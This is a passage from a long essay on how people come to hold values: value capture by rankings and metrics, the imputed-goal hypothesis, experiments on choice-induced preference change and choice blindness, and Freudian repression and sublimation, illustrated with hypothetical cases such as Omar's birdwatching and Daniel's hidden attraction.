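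Ana may reason that a well-known school would give her more influence, weigh this against the clinic, and choose either school. Nguyen would not call that value capture, because Ana is using the ranking for her own purposes. She is captured if "the best school" comes to mean the one with the highest rank, and she stops asking what she wanted from a legal education. She may not notice, because she can still say that she wants to help tenants while judging every option by its rank.

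Nguyen relies here on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among prospective students and found that rankings came to dominate most students' choices. He accepts that some applicants were only responding to employers, who also care about rankings. It must often be hard to tell from online posts whether an applicant had changed values or was being prudent.

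Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that captured values fit people badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home from climbing trips happy. Someone who accepts a score as it stands never makes that kind of adjustment. Nguyen does not think value capture is bad because the value comes from outside, since nearly everyone gets their values from family, friends and culture to begin with. He is undecided about whether it is bad because the person loses their autonomy, since people often buy a step counter precisely so that it will change what they care about.

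Nguyen argues in his 2024 paper that better scores would not solve the problem, though he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a conversation for Persuasion that calling for them is the standard response. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and only people who knew the place could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it useful to a distant official but a much poorer guide to whether a family can live on the land. Institutions need measures that are uniform in this way, but people do better with values that suit their own circumstances.

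Mounk raises a different difficulty, summarised in a forum post called *Metrics*: without measures, you often don't know whether your work is achieving anything. A charity that ignored its results to keep its values subtle would serve people badly. Nguyen can agree, since he doesn't object to using a measure if you regularly check it against what you really want. But it is hard to keep checking. He reports that many people started wearing a step counter for their health and found years later that they had forgotten about everything except the steps.

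His own history is similar. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, named after his latest book, tells how he absorbed the rankings that other philosophers talked about, though nobody told him to care about them. He became so bored with his writing that he nearly left the profession, then gave up the rankings and followed his curiosity. By January 2026 the book was out, and Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) had applied the idea to his own profession.

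Value capture also raises a problem for self-determination theory. Nguyen points out that captured people can be wholehearted and full of energy, like a businessman who cares only about money. Such a man has no inner conflict, because he has no other values left for money to conflict with. If integration means harmony among a person's values, he seems to have achieved it by having fewer of them. Deci and Ryan could reply that he never freely examined the value, or that the money is a substitute for needs that went unmet. They would then be judging his value by its history and its effects on him, and no longer by how well it fits with the rest of what he cares about. (Philosophers have proposed several other tests of whether a value is really one's own.)

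### A need is not yet a value

Deci and Ryan's claim that people have innate needs can make integration look like a kind of discovery. They hold that some desires are linked to our psychological design and others are by-products of needs that went unmet. On this view, Maya came to value honesty because it gave her something she had needed since birth, such as closeness to other people.

But a person can have a need without already holding the value that eventually meets it, just as Maya could enjoy company before she was loyal. Deci and Ryan themselves say that people satisfy the same three needs through different behaviour in different cultures. Maya's honesty was a new attitude. Her parents supplied the rule, and she helped create the attitude by working out what the rule required of her as Tom's friend.

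She could discover that honesty suited her. Nguyen's climbing shows the same combination of creation and discovery. Before he climbed, he had no view about graceful climbing, so he could not have discovered that he already valued it. He came to value it, and then learned from how he felt on the way home that this value suited him and the scale of difficulty did not.

A value can suit the person who holds it without being good. Deci and Ryan think that people naturally take over the values of their group, and that warmth, competence and freedom help them do so. They also describe antisocial behaviour as a reaction to unmet needs, so they might expect people to integrate cruel values less easily. But an affectionate family that reasons with its children can pass on contempt for the neighbours along with honesty, and a child may fit the two together without much trouble.

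## Inferring what one values from what one has done

A woman who realises she has spent every free Saturday for a year at an animal shelter may conclude that animals matter a great deal to her. They may have mattered to her from the start, in which case she has discovered a value. But she may have first gone because a friend offered her a lift, and kept going out of habit. In that case, her conclusion could cause animals to start mattering to her.

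In 2022 tsvibt proposed that people acquire many of their values by treating their past behaviour as if one consistent agent had produced it, asking what that agent was trying to achieve, and adopting the answer as a goal. On this hypothesis, they then pursue the goal more deliberately, which gives them new behaviour to interpret, and the process repeats. A goal that a person reads into their past is called an imputed goal.

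Suppose a boy called Omar has a bedroom overlooking a garden. Like everyone, he tends to look at things that move, so he often watches the birds. When he is eleven, he notices how many hours he has spent at the window. He wonders what someone who did that would want, decides that he must be interested in birds, and starts acting like someone who is. He borrows a field guide, keeps a list of species and cycles to a marsh at dawn.

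By seventeen Omar has more of his own actions to interpret, including the lists, the mornings at the marsh, and a letter to the council against draining it, which he signed because a friend from the bird club handed it to him. An interest in birds no longer seems to explain them all. He thinks someone who had done these things would be trying to protect wild places, so he adopts that goal too. The next year he is campaigning to save a peat bog with hardly any birds on it. Omar started with an inherited bias of attention, and by interpreting his own actions twice he has arrived at a value that nobody could have found in that bias.

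The hypothesis offers a way around Turner's problem that genes cannot easily refer to concepts. Evolution would only have needed to supply some rough tendencies and a habit of making sense of them. tsvibt suggests that people might learn to fear death this way. They already avoid pain, illness, injury and being alone, and death resembles an extreme version of each, so avoiding death looks like the aim behind avoiding the others.

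People may also infer goals from the behaviour of others. tsvibt borrows an example from the psychologist Jordan Peterson, in which a toddler reaches for a glass sculpture and her mother grabs her hand. The girl learns that leaving the sculpture as it is matters more than her wish to explore it, at least to her mother. A child who infers her parents' goals this way might end up with a tidier version of their values than they have, which tsvibt compares to the fanaticism of converts.

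### What the hypothesis leaves open

Omar's history supports other interpretations. He may have wanted to get out of the house, complete lists, or please his friend. tsvibt admits that the hypothesis does not specify how people choose among interpretations, and gives the example of babies' special interest in snakes. As they grow up, they might infer from this interest that snakes are dangerous, but they could equally infer that snakes are good to eat. Babies are also interested in faces, and they do not usually conclude from this that people are a threat. Unless something limits the possible interpretations, the hypothesis could explain almost any value after the fact.

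It is also hard to find a prediction that rival explanations do not share. If Omar campaigns only to impress the bird club, he should lose interest when nobody will know what he does, but if he has adopted the goal of saving the marsh, he should carry on. tsvibt thinks this difference is real but weak, because people who want to impress others can never be sure they are unobserved. Omar could also have copied the other members without attributing a goal to anyone. If he had announced at the start that he wanted to save the marsh and then got better at it, he would only have been learning to pursue a goal he already had.

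tsvibt's unanswered question about fictitious and tacit goals applies to Omar as well. If he already had a tacit concern for wild places, he might have been upset at twelve when a neighbour felled an old tree, or have taken the overgrown path when the road was just as quick. If he did such things only after reinterpreting his past, the goal was probably new. An experimenter need not rely on anyone's memory of such things, and can record what someone prefers, alter what that person believes about their own behaviour, and see whether the preference changes.

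Such experiments began long before tsvibt's essay. tsvibt notes that the essay's hypothesis is similar to self-perception theory, which the social psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s. According to Bem, people partly learn their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. They rely on this most when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. Bem was mainly explaining how people come to think they have an attitude. tsvibt adds that they then act on it, and that repeating this process can make their behaviour more coherent.

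*Why Do I Think I Have Values?*, a forum post, suggests why people might see a consistent agent in their own behaviour. Our ancestors had to predict their rivals, and overestimating a rival's sense of purpose was safer than underestimating it. The post proposes that people interpret themselves the same way, but it offers no direct evidence for this, and a method for predicting rivals need not be accurate about oneself. If tsvibt is right, though, an inaccurate self-description could become more accurate once the person began to live up to it.

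The main alternative to Bem's theory has been Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger held that people feel uncomfortable when their conduct and attitudes conflict, and may change an attitude to relieve the discomfort. Someone who has turned down a good job might come to dislike it because regret is unpleasant. On Bem's account, the same person would calmly infer that they must not have liked the job much.

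### Whether choosing changes what people like

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the experiment that researchers have used most often to study this. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The usual finding is that the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers call this spreading and measure it as:

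spreading = places the chosen item rises + places the rejected item falls

After choosing between two options, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. For half a century psychologists took this effect, called spreading, as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In 2010 Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that spreading could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose John ranks a Monet seventh and a Chagall ninth, then chooses the Chagall. Rankings are imprecise, and his choice suggests that he liked the Chagall more than his ranking showed. When he ranks the pictures again, the Chagall will probably move up. The standard method counts this as an effect of his choice, though he may have liked the Chagall just as much before he chose it.

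To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half of the students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. Spreading averaged 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, which was not a significant difference. The second group had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints again, so their choices could not have caused the change in their rankings. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. Spreading averaged 1.94 places among those who chose first and 0.94 among those who chose last. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but choice may still have had a real effect.

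Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem behind the objection is wrong as stated, although a version of it holds in a particular case. The old method can still mislead, because the students spread their rankings before choosing.

Researchers therefore began to use designs that remove the problem, often by including a group that chooses last. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reviewed the four studies then available and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants. It estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no sign that unpublished failures explained it.

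Choice therefore seems to change preferences a little, though perhaps not every kind of preference. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large experiment on decisions under risk, with real incentives and a preregistered analysis plan, that found no such effect.

### Changes of mind before the choice

Both dissonance theory and self-perception theory place the change in values after the choice. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested whether it starts sooner. They had 178 people rate snacks on a 100-point scale, choose between pairs, and rate the snacks again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks while making each choice. In the final ratings, the gap between the snacks had shifted about 2 points in favour of the chosen one. In the two groups that also rated during the choice, the shift was 4.0 and 6.5 points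 at that stage, and then shrank.

Psychologists call such changes coherence shifts, because a person's evaluations move to fit the decision they are reaching. In the earlier *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (2021), Lee and Holyoak found that the shift extended to people's opinions of how nutritious and pleasant each snack was. Tasks without an explicit choice, such as judging how similar two snacks were, produced the same general pattern.

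This makes it unlikely that people change their preferences only by looking back at what they chose. Lee and Holyoak think that first ratings are rough and that considering the options makes them more precise. Someone comparing an apple with a biscuit may remember that the biscuit is dry. It was just as dry when they rated it highly a few minutes earlier, so to that extent they are discovering how much they like it. But the shift didn't last, as it should have if greater precision were the whole explanation. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people also exaggerate the difference between the options while choosing, because this makes the decision easier.

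Even infants may show a simple form of the effect. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments on choice-induced preference with 189 infants too young to speak. A baby who loses interest in a toy is unlikely to be asking what goal would make sense of her past actions. A process that doesn't require self-interpretation could also be at work in adults.

### Explaining a choice one never made

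A different method changes what people believe they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked the participant why they had chosen it. In three of these six, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap in the face the participant had rejected.

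Participants noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting cases where they said later that something had seemed odd. After the other swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. This failure to notice a changed choice is called choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and others had first demonstrated it in 2005, and researchers have since found it with jam, tea and moral opinions.

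Participants then chose between the same pairs again, this time without any swaps. They picked the same face as before 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap the first time, but only 56.6% of the time when there had been one. They also gave higher ratings to the faces they had originally rejected when they saw each face alone at the end. The experimenters reversed choices at random, so Chen and Risen's objection does not apply to this result.

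Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 40 more people to test whether participants came to like the swapped face because they had looked at it for longer. After a swap, participants kept to their original choice about 62% of the time. When the experimenter openly gave them the rejected face to look at for ten seconds, they kept to their original choice 78% of the time. Extra viewing may have had some influence, but believing that they had chosen the face had more.

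The participants' consistency when nobody interfered suggests that they had a preference to begin with, though probably not a strong one. After a swap, many of them acquired the opposite preference. If they had examined their feelings then, they would have found a real liking for the second face and might well have thought it had been there from the start. We know otherwise only because the experimenters recorded their original choices. So a value can feel like a discovery even when a mistaken belief about one's own conduct helped create it.

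The effect does not depend on a real choice. Johansson and colleagues describe experiments by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and others in which participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen actually showed nonsense symbols. The experimenters then told participants they had picked one of the destinations, and participants rated it more highly than before. Some of the changes were still there three years later.

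Johansson and colleagues think Bem's theory explains their results better than dissonance theory does. They cite a study in which people's pupils widened when they spotted a swap but not when they missed it, which suggests that those who missed it felt no conflict. They accept that more experiments are needed, since the two theories make almost the same predictions.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to political opinions, which are much closer to values than a choice between faces is. In the first experiment, 140 people answered questions about current political issues, and the researchers secretly changed some answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions again a week later, their opinions had moved towards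 the false answers.

The shift was larger among participants who had also given arguments for the false answers. Psychologists call this confabulation, sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real ones. Similar studies around real elections led Strandberg, in *The malleability of political attitudes*, to think that confabulated reasons play an important part in such changes. People who defend a position may persuade themselves with their own arguments, whether or not they also infer anything from having held it. A week is also short compared with how long most political loyalties last.

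### Arbitrary prices and consistent answers

In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, Tom has to whitewash a fence and pretends that it is a treat, until his friends pay him for a turn. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people in general know if an experience is good or bad for them. They started from an experiment they had published two years earlier. Business students considered whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, which are effectively random. The students then gave the most they would pay. For the same bottle of Côtes du Rhône, those with numbers in the lowest fifth offered an average of $8.64, and those in the highest fifth offered $27.91.

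Yet the students all priced a better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first valuation is largely accidental but later ones are consistent with it. An economist who saw only the prices would think these students had settled tastes.

In one of the 2005 experiments, Ariely told 146 of his students that he would read Walt Whitman's poetry aloud for 15 minutes. He asked half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if they were paid $2. When they learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8% of the second. The students might have taken the question as a hint about how good the reading would be. So in another experiment, students first heard a minute of it, and could see on the page both questions and that the last digit of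 their number decided which one they answered. Even then, 49% of those who had considered paying were willing to attend for free, compared with 9% of those who had considered being paid.

These students acted as if they had asked what sort of event they were dealing with and then stuck to the answer, which is similar to what tsvibt describes. But the price effect has proved less reliable than it seemed from the original figures. The economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the random-price procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries. Students can also know whether they like wine without knowing what a bottle costs in the shops.

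### Essays against one's own opinion

The most serious recent setback for this line of research concerns induced compliance experiments, in which participants write an essay defending a view they reject. Experimenters remind some participants that they are free to refuse and simply tell the others to write. If people change their attitudes to fit what they have done, those who feel free to refuse should change more. Dissonance theory predicts this because people who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Bem's theory also predicts it, because what a person writes under orders is poor evidence of what they believe.

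In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. They found no significant difference in attitude change between participants who had more choice and those who had less. People who wrote against their own opinion did change their attitudes more than people who wrote on a neutral subject, possibly because they had spent several minutes thinking of arguments for the other side. That explanation would also fit Strandberg's results.

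The study may not have made participants feel free enough, or its essay may have been too mild to cause discomfort. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to commentaries on the replication, argues that the problem goes beyond one experiment, since much of the earlier research used too few participants and did not share its data and methods openly. The replication's result weakens the claim that people routinely infer their attitudes from what they have freely done, but it does not undermine the findings on choice blindness, which come from a different procedure.

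### From snacks to lasting values

Changing a snack's rating by two points out of a hundred is very different from giving up one's weekends to save a peat bog. But the imputed-goal hypothesis does not need large steps, because each new goal leads to more behaviour that seems to confirm it. Johansson and colleagues likewise suggest that people who unknowingly get something other than what they chose may start a loop in which they go on preferring it. However, these experiments followed people through one or two rounds, not through years of acting on a new preference and interpreting the results. Lee and Holyoak mention studies in which shifts had faded after ten days, or after only fifteen minutes filled with other tasks. Small changes could build up over a lifetime, or most could fade before the next one occurred.

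Some evidence comes from a well-known finding, which tsvibt cites, that people are much more willing to put a big, ugly sign in their front garden if they have already agreed to display a small one with a similar message. They may have concluded from displaying the small sign that they cared about the cause. But tsvibt also notes research in which people who had done something good felt entitled to do something less good afterwards. Omar might decide, after signing one letter about the marsh, that he had done his share. Neither finding gives the hypothesis much support unless one can predict which of these will happen.

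Ariely and colleagues think important decisions may be even more open to accidental influences than judgments about a poetry reading, because marriages, careers and emigration all mix good and bad experiences that are hard to add up. This is plausible for the moment of decision. But Ariely's students heard only a minute of Whitman, while a person who takes the wrong job has thousands of hours to find out that they dislike it, and friends who will point out how often they complain.

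Gary Isaacs's case is a problem for any strong version of the hypothesis. His degrees and jobs suggested that he wanted a successful career, so if people simply adopted the goal that best fitted their past, he should have become a contented banker. He may have been interpreting a different part of his past, which included his juggling and his application to clown college. But we would still have to explain why he picked that part, and the natural answer is that he already cared about it.

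Bem's theory fits this case better, because it predicts that past behaviour has most influence when feelings are weak. Isaacs knew that he had not had fun in ages, so he had less need to look at what he had done. At eleven, Omar had no strong feelings about birds, and the hours he had spent at the window may have been most of the evidence he had about whether he cared about them. Imputed goals are therefore likely to matter most when a person first takes up an interest, and less after years of enjoying it or being bored by it.

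Better evidence would come from people who have committed months or years to something. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, discusses research on military conscription, initiation rituals in student fraternities, and groups whose prophecies did not come true. Conscription is especially useful where a lottery decides who serves, since the men called up should not differ beforehand from the others. But even if former soldiers valued the army more, they could have learned to value it from their comrades or found something in it worth valuing. To show that the men had inferred the value from their own service, researchers would also have to change what they believed about a year of their lives, which could not be done with a card trick.

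## Uncovering a desire that was hidden

At eleven, Omar's feelings about birds really were weak. But a feeling can also seem weak because the person who has it is keeping it out of mind. Suppose Daniel grew up in a strict religious family that spoke of homosexuality with disgust. At nineteen he shared a room with a friend, Luke. When Luke found a girlfriend, Daniel slept badly for a month and told himself he was worried about his exams. At thirty-two he realises that he was in love with Luke and that he has always been attracted to men.

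People often have a story like this in mind when they talk about discovering who they are. Daniel has discovered an attraction, which is a desire and not yet a value. He may or may not come to endorse it and value a life with another man. But the attraction seems to have affected his feelings and conduct for thirteen years before he recognised it.

### Freud on repression

The standard account of how someone could miss so strong a desire is Sigmund Freud's *Repression*, published in German in 1915 and in James Strachey's English translation in 1957. Freud asks why anyone would push a drive away when satisfying one is always pleasant. According to Bibliomania's *Repression*, a study guide to the paper, he did not think that people repress hunger or pain when these become unbearable, so discomfort alone cannot be the reason. He answered that a wish can be pleasant to satisfy and still conflict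 with other things the person wants. Daniel would enjoy kissing Luke, but he would also risk losing his parents' love and his own good opinion of himself. Repression occurs when the expected pain is stronger than the expected pleasure.

Freud thought this happens in two stages. In the first, the idea that represents the drive never reaches awareness, and the drive becomes fixed to that idea. As a boy, Daniel never has the thought that he would like to hold another boy's hand. In the second, he also pushes away thoughts that have become connected with the idea, so at nineteen he does not notice how often he thinks about Luke.

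The wish continues to exist, so keeping it out of awareness takes constant effort, and it can return in disguise. In the 1915 paper, Freud describes a patient whose love for his father, mixed with fear of him, vanished from awareness and came back as a terror of wolves. Freud thought hidden wishes could also return in dreams. In *Dream Psychology*, he traces one of his own dreams to thoughts he had not known he had, and concludes that the dream was obscure because he wanted to conceal them.

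Psychoanalysts claim to reverse this process. The patient says whatever comes to mind, however trivial or embarrassing. Freud expected remote and distorted offshoots of the wish to slip into what the patient says. The analyst traces these back and suggests what the wish might be. The patient usually resists the suggestion. If the treatment goes well, he eventually recognises the wish as his own, and his symptoms ease.

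### Whether the analyst put it there

Suppose Daniel consults an analyst who believes that sleeplessness after a friend finds a partner usually means hidden love. She asks more questions about Luke than about the exams, and she looks interested whenever Daniel mentions him. Daniel wants to be a good patient, so he remembers more and more about Luke. By the spring he agrees with her, and she counts his agreement as further evidence for her theory.

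The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made this problem central to his criticism of Freud in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Freud knew about the danger of suggestion, and in a 1917 lecture he replied that an analyst can talk a patient into believing a theory, but that the patient will overcome his conflicts only if the ideas he is given "tally with what is real in him". Grünbaum pointed out that this defence works only if correct insight into what was repressed is necessary for a lasting cure, and if analysis does produce such cures. But some patients recover without treatment, and others recover through therapies that don't look for repressed wishes. Daniel's sleep might improve because he has someone to talk to, so sleeping better would not show that the analyst was right about Luke.

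Grünbaum added that free association could not establish the cause of a symptom even if the patient were free of any influence. If Daniel starts from his sleeplessness and arrives at a memory of Luke, this shows that the two are linked in his mind, but not that love for Luke kept him awake.

The philosopher Jim Hopkins replied that we often identify a motive by how well its content fits what it explains. Freud reported that when he ate salty food in the evening, he would dream of drinking. We can connect the thirst with the dream without a controlled trial, because the dream depicts what a thirsty person wants. Hopkins argued that we understand one another's actions this way every day, and that psychoanalysis extends the method to motives that are harder to see.

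This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the example is unusually favourable. Freud woke up thirsty, so he had evidence of the thirst apart from the dream. An analyst often has no evidence of a repressed wish except the dreams and symptoms it is supposed to explain. Daniel's case would be much stronger if he found a diary from when he was nineteen, which he had not reread and his analyst had never seen, and it was full of entries about Luke and barely mentioned exams.

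Suggestion might also create the desire itself, as well as the evidence for it. Johansson and colleagues' participants came to prefer a face because they wrongly believed they had chosen it. Someone who wrongly concluded in therapy that he had always wanted to be a painter might take up painting and come to want to be a painter. Sexual attraction seems much harder to alter. After reviewing attempts to change people's sexual orientation, the American Psychological Association concluded in 2009 that they are unlikely to succeed. If Daniel finds that men attract him, his analyst probably did not cause the attraction, though she may still be wrong about Luke.

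### Measuring an attraction that people do not report

Experiments can look for hidden attractions without an analyst. Weinstein, Ryan and colleagues (2012), in *Parental Autonomy Support and Discrepancies Between Implicit and Explicit Sexual Identities*, used a sorting task. Participants saw words and pictures on a screen, such as the word "homosexual" or an image of a straight couple, and pressed one key for "gay" and another for "straight". Before each item, the word "me" or "others" appeared for 35 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice it. The researchers assumed that people who associate themselves with being gay would sort the gay items faster after "me". Using the logarithms of the reaction times, they calculated:

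implicit score = time to sort straight items after "me" − time to sort gay items after "me"

The researchers first checked the measure on 49 people. Those who called themselves gay or lesbian averaged 0.15, those who said bisexual 0.07, and those who said straight 0.00. Among another 92 people, those with higher scores chose to look at somewhat more pictures of attractive people of their own sex, even after the researchers adjusted for stated orientation (a correlation of 0.27).

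Four studies with a total of 643 students compared these scores with how the students described themselves on a scale from straight to gay. The students also reported whether their parents had let them voice opinions and be themselves when they were children. In the first study, implicit scores and self-descriptions were correlated among students who remembered their fathers as allowing this, but not reliably among those who remembered their fathers as controlling. In the later studies, the gap between the two was widest among students who saw their fathers as both controlling and homophobic. The results for mothers were inconsistent.

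The studies also linked the gap to hostility. Among students who described themselves as straight, those with higher implicit scores expressed more homophobia in each of the first three studies. In the second study, students in the United States and Germany also chose punishments for minor offences. In one case, a man called Tim is caught speeding while he phones a friend about his date, who is called Stephan in one version and Stephanie in the other. Self-described straight students with higher implicit scores gave harsher punishments to the characters who seemed gay. In the third study, such students were more likely to complete word fragments aggressively after the word "gay" flashed up, for instance by turning "ki__" into "kill" rather than "kiss". Weinstein and colleagues interpret this hostility as reaction formation, Freud's term for adopting an attitude opposed to a feeling one cannot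 accept.

The measure is too imprecise to identify a hidden attraction in any particular person. Straight participants' scores varied so widely in the first check that, if they followed a bell curve, about one in seven would have exceeded the gay and lesbian average. A quick association between "me" and "gay" might also come from worry. A straight student taunted as gay by classmates could score high and strongly dislike the subject without being attracted to his own sex. Weinstein and colleagues found that scores were unrelated to attitudes toward homosexuality in participants' home communities, but did not report measuring such worries.

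Even if the attraction was real, it may not have been repressed, because some students may have known about it and kept quiet. The studies relied on memories of childhood and did not follow families over time, so they cannot establish that parents caused the gap. Weinstein and colleagues call the causal story speculative. Students who thought their parents were homophobic also tended to be more homophobic, so some may simply have learned the attitude at home.

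Weinstein and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Adams, Wright and Lohr that measured something closer to desire. It found that men with homophobic attitudes showed more physical arousal at same-sex erotic material, although they reported less. But arousal can come from anxiety as well as attraction. The research makes it plausible that some people have attractions they do not acknowledge, but Daniel's month of bad sleep is better evidence about his own case.

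### What a blocked drive can become

If reaction formation occurs, a desire that someone cannot accept can produce a new attitude opposed to it. Friedrich Nietzsche and Freud both thought that a blocked drive could also develop into something the person is glad to have, which they called sublimation.

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche suggests that passionate love developed in Christian Europe because Christian morality put pressure on the sex drive. On his account, people who could not simply act on their desire turned it into devotion to one person, with its poetry and self-sacrifice. Although Nietzsche hated much of Christian morality, he thought this love was real, something new that the pressure had produced from an old drive.

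In a 1908 essay, Freud defined sublimation as a drive's ability to exchange its sexual aim for a nonsexual but psychologically related one. Repression keeps a wish out of awareness without changing it, whereas sublimation gives the drive a different outlet. In 1911 he proposed that sublimated attraction to one's own sex contributes to friendship, comradeship and love of humanity.

Suppose that at twenty-four Daniel joined a lifeboat crew made up mostly of men. He loved being one of them, and before long he cared enough about the work itself to go out in a gale for people he had never met. Freud might say that Daniel's attraction to men had found an outlet in the crew's comradeship. If so, Daniel formed a new value from a desire he already had. He did not simply discover the value, because attraction to men is different from concern for strangers at sea. The attraction supplied much of his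 enthusiasm, while the lifeboat station, the training and the crew determined what he became enthusiastic about, which in another town might have been a choir.

When Daniel recognises his attraction, he may wonder whether he ever really cared about the lifeboat. If he falls in love with a man and loses interest in the crew within weeks, the work was probably a substitute. If he keeps answering calls at three in the morning, the work has become a final end for him, much as the sea did for Allport's sailor, and the value is no less his because it began in a blocked desire.

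But Freud found it hard to say how sublimation differs from a symptom, since both are indirect outlets for a drive. He often relied on the fact that society approves of art and science but not of phobias. In *Freud and Nietzsche on Sublimation* (2009), the philosopher Ken Gemes finds a better answer in Nietzsche, one that doesn't depend on social approval. On this account, sublimation brings a drive into harmony with the rest of the person, while a symptom leaves it split off and in conflict with them. Daniel's lifeboat work would count as sublimation if it suits his other aims, and as something closer to a symptom if he volunteers compulsively and dreads every shift.

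Sublimation is easy to find in a life after the fact. Freud argued in 1910 that Leonardo da Vinci had turned most of his sexual drive into scientific curiosity. Part of his argument relied on Leonardo's memory of a vulture from infancy, which Freud connected with an Egyptian mother goddess. The bird was actually a kite, which had been mistranslated as a vulture. Freud's method did not help him notice the mistake, though the mistake does not show that Leonardo's curiosity was unrelated to sex.

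Emily Kim, Veronika Zeppenfeld and Dov Cohen offer a little experimental evidence in *Sublimation, Culture, and Creativity* (2013). They reported that Protestants produced more creative artwork after the experimenters led them to feel a forbidden sexual desire or made them suppress anger. The feeling had an effect only when it was forbidden or suppressed. But making more creative artwork during an experiment is not the same as acquiring a value, and the effect did not appear among Catholics or Jews.

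### Whose side the true self is on

Daniel is now attracted to men and still holds some of a faith that condemns it. His sister tells him that he has finally found himself. His mother says that this isn't who he is. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2011) discusses a similar real case. Mark Pierpont, a prominent figure in the evangelical effort to "cure" gay people, was struggling against his own attraction to men. He had joined the effort by handing out tracts in gay bars. One might think that his desires revealed who he really was and his religion made him deny it, or that his faith mattered most to him and sleeping with a man would have betrayed it.

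Pierpont knew about his desires, so they were not repressed. But even if we know everything he wanted, we still don't know which part of him to call his true self. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes the writer Noah Millman, who thinks the real Pierpont was the man in conflict, because the desire and the resistance both came from him. Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay* similarly observes that gay Christians may have to give up something basic to their nature whichever side they choose.

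Most people do take a side, and Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) investigated how they decide. In their first study, participants read about people who had changed. They were more likely to say the new behaviour reflected the person's true self when the change was morally good. In the second, about 200 liberals and conservatives read about changes they disagreed about morally. Each group tended to see the true self in the changes that matched its own values.

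Their third study used a case like Pierpont's. Some participants read about a Christian who believed homosexuality was wrong but felt attracted to men. Others read about a man who believed homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Liberals tended to place the true self with the attraction in the first story and with the tolerant belief in the second. Conservatives were less inclined to do so. The liberals' pattern doesn't fit the idea that people identify the true self with feelings, or the idea that they identify it with considered beliefs, because either would lead them to make the same choice in both stories.

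Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. They measured effects by partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in answers associated with one factor after setting the others aside. When participants had to choose between the true self and a more superficial part of the person, the effect of moral goodness was 0.20, compared with 0.39 in the original study, and the effect of political views was 0.35, compared with 0.04. These results are not exactly comparable with the original ones because Lee and Feldman changed some of the materials and let people describe themselves as independent. They did not repeat the third study, partly because its references to religion were sensitive, so the evidence about a case like Pierpont's is less secure than the general finding.

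Judgments about a person's true self depend on more than moral approval. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a student, Sandra, who feels drawn to one subject and keeps reading about it at night, but concludes whenever she reflects that she ought to study another. Neither subject is morally better. Philosophers have traditionally identified the true self with what a person endorses on reflection, but according to the blog, most people identify Sandra's with the subject she feels drawn to. If so, Daniel's sister has two reasons to think that he has found himself. She approves of the attraction, and it is an urge he did not choose.

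Observers' morals also affect what they think other people value. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2015), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, discuss experiments in which the description of a person's mind stays the same and only details bearing on whether the person's behaviour is morally good change. These changes alter people's judgments about what the person values.

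These findings weaken one kind of evidence for discovery. Daniel's sister and mother could agree about everything he felt at nineteen and still disagree about whether he has found himself or lost his way, so their verdicts depend more on what they approve of than on when his attraction began. The students in Bench and colleagues' study, who saw changes for the better as discoveries, may have been judging themselves and their friends in the same way.

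Daniel may judge himself in this way too. While he thinks homosexuality is wrong, he may dismiss his attraction as a passing temptation. If he later decides it isn't wrong, perhaps because a friend persuades him, he may begin to describe the same feelings as part of who he always was. His sense of discovery would then have resulted from his endorsement of those feelings.

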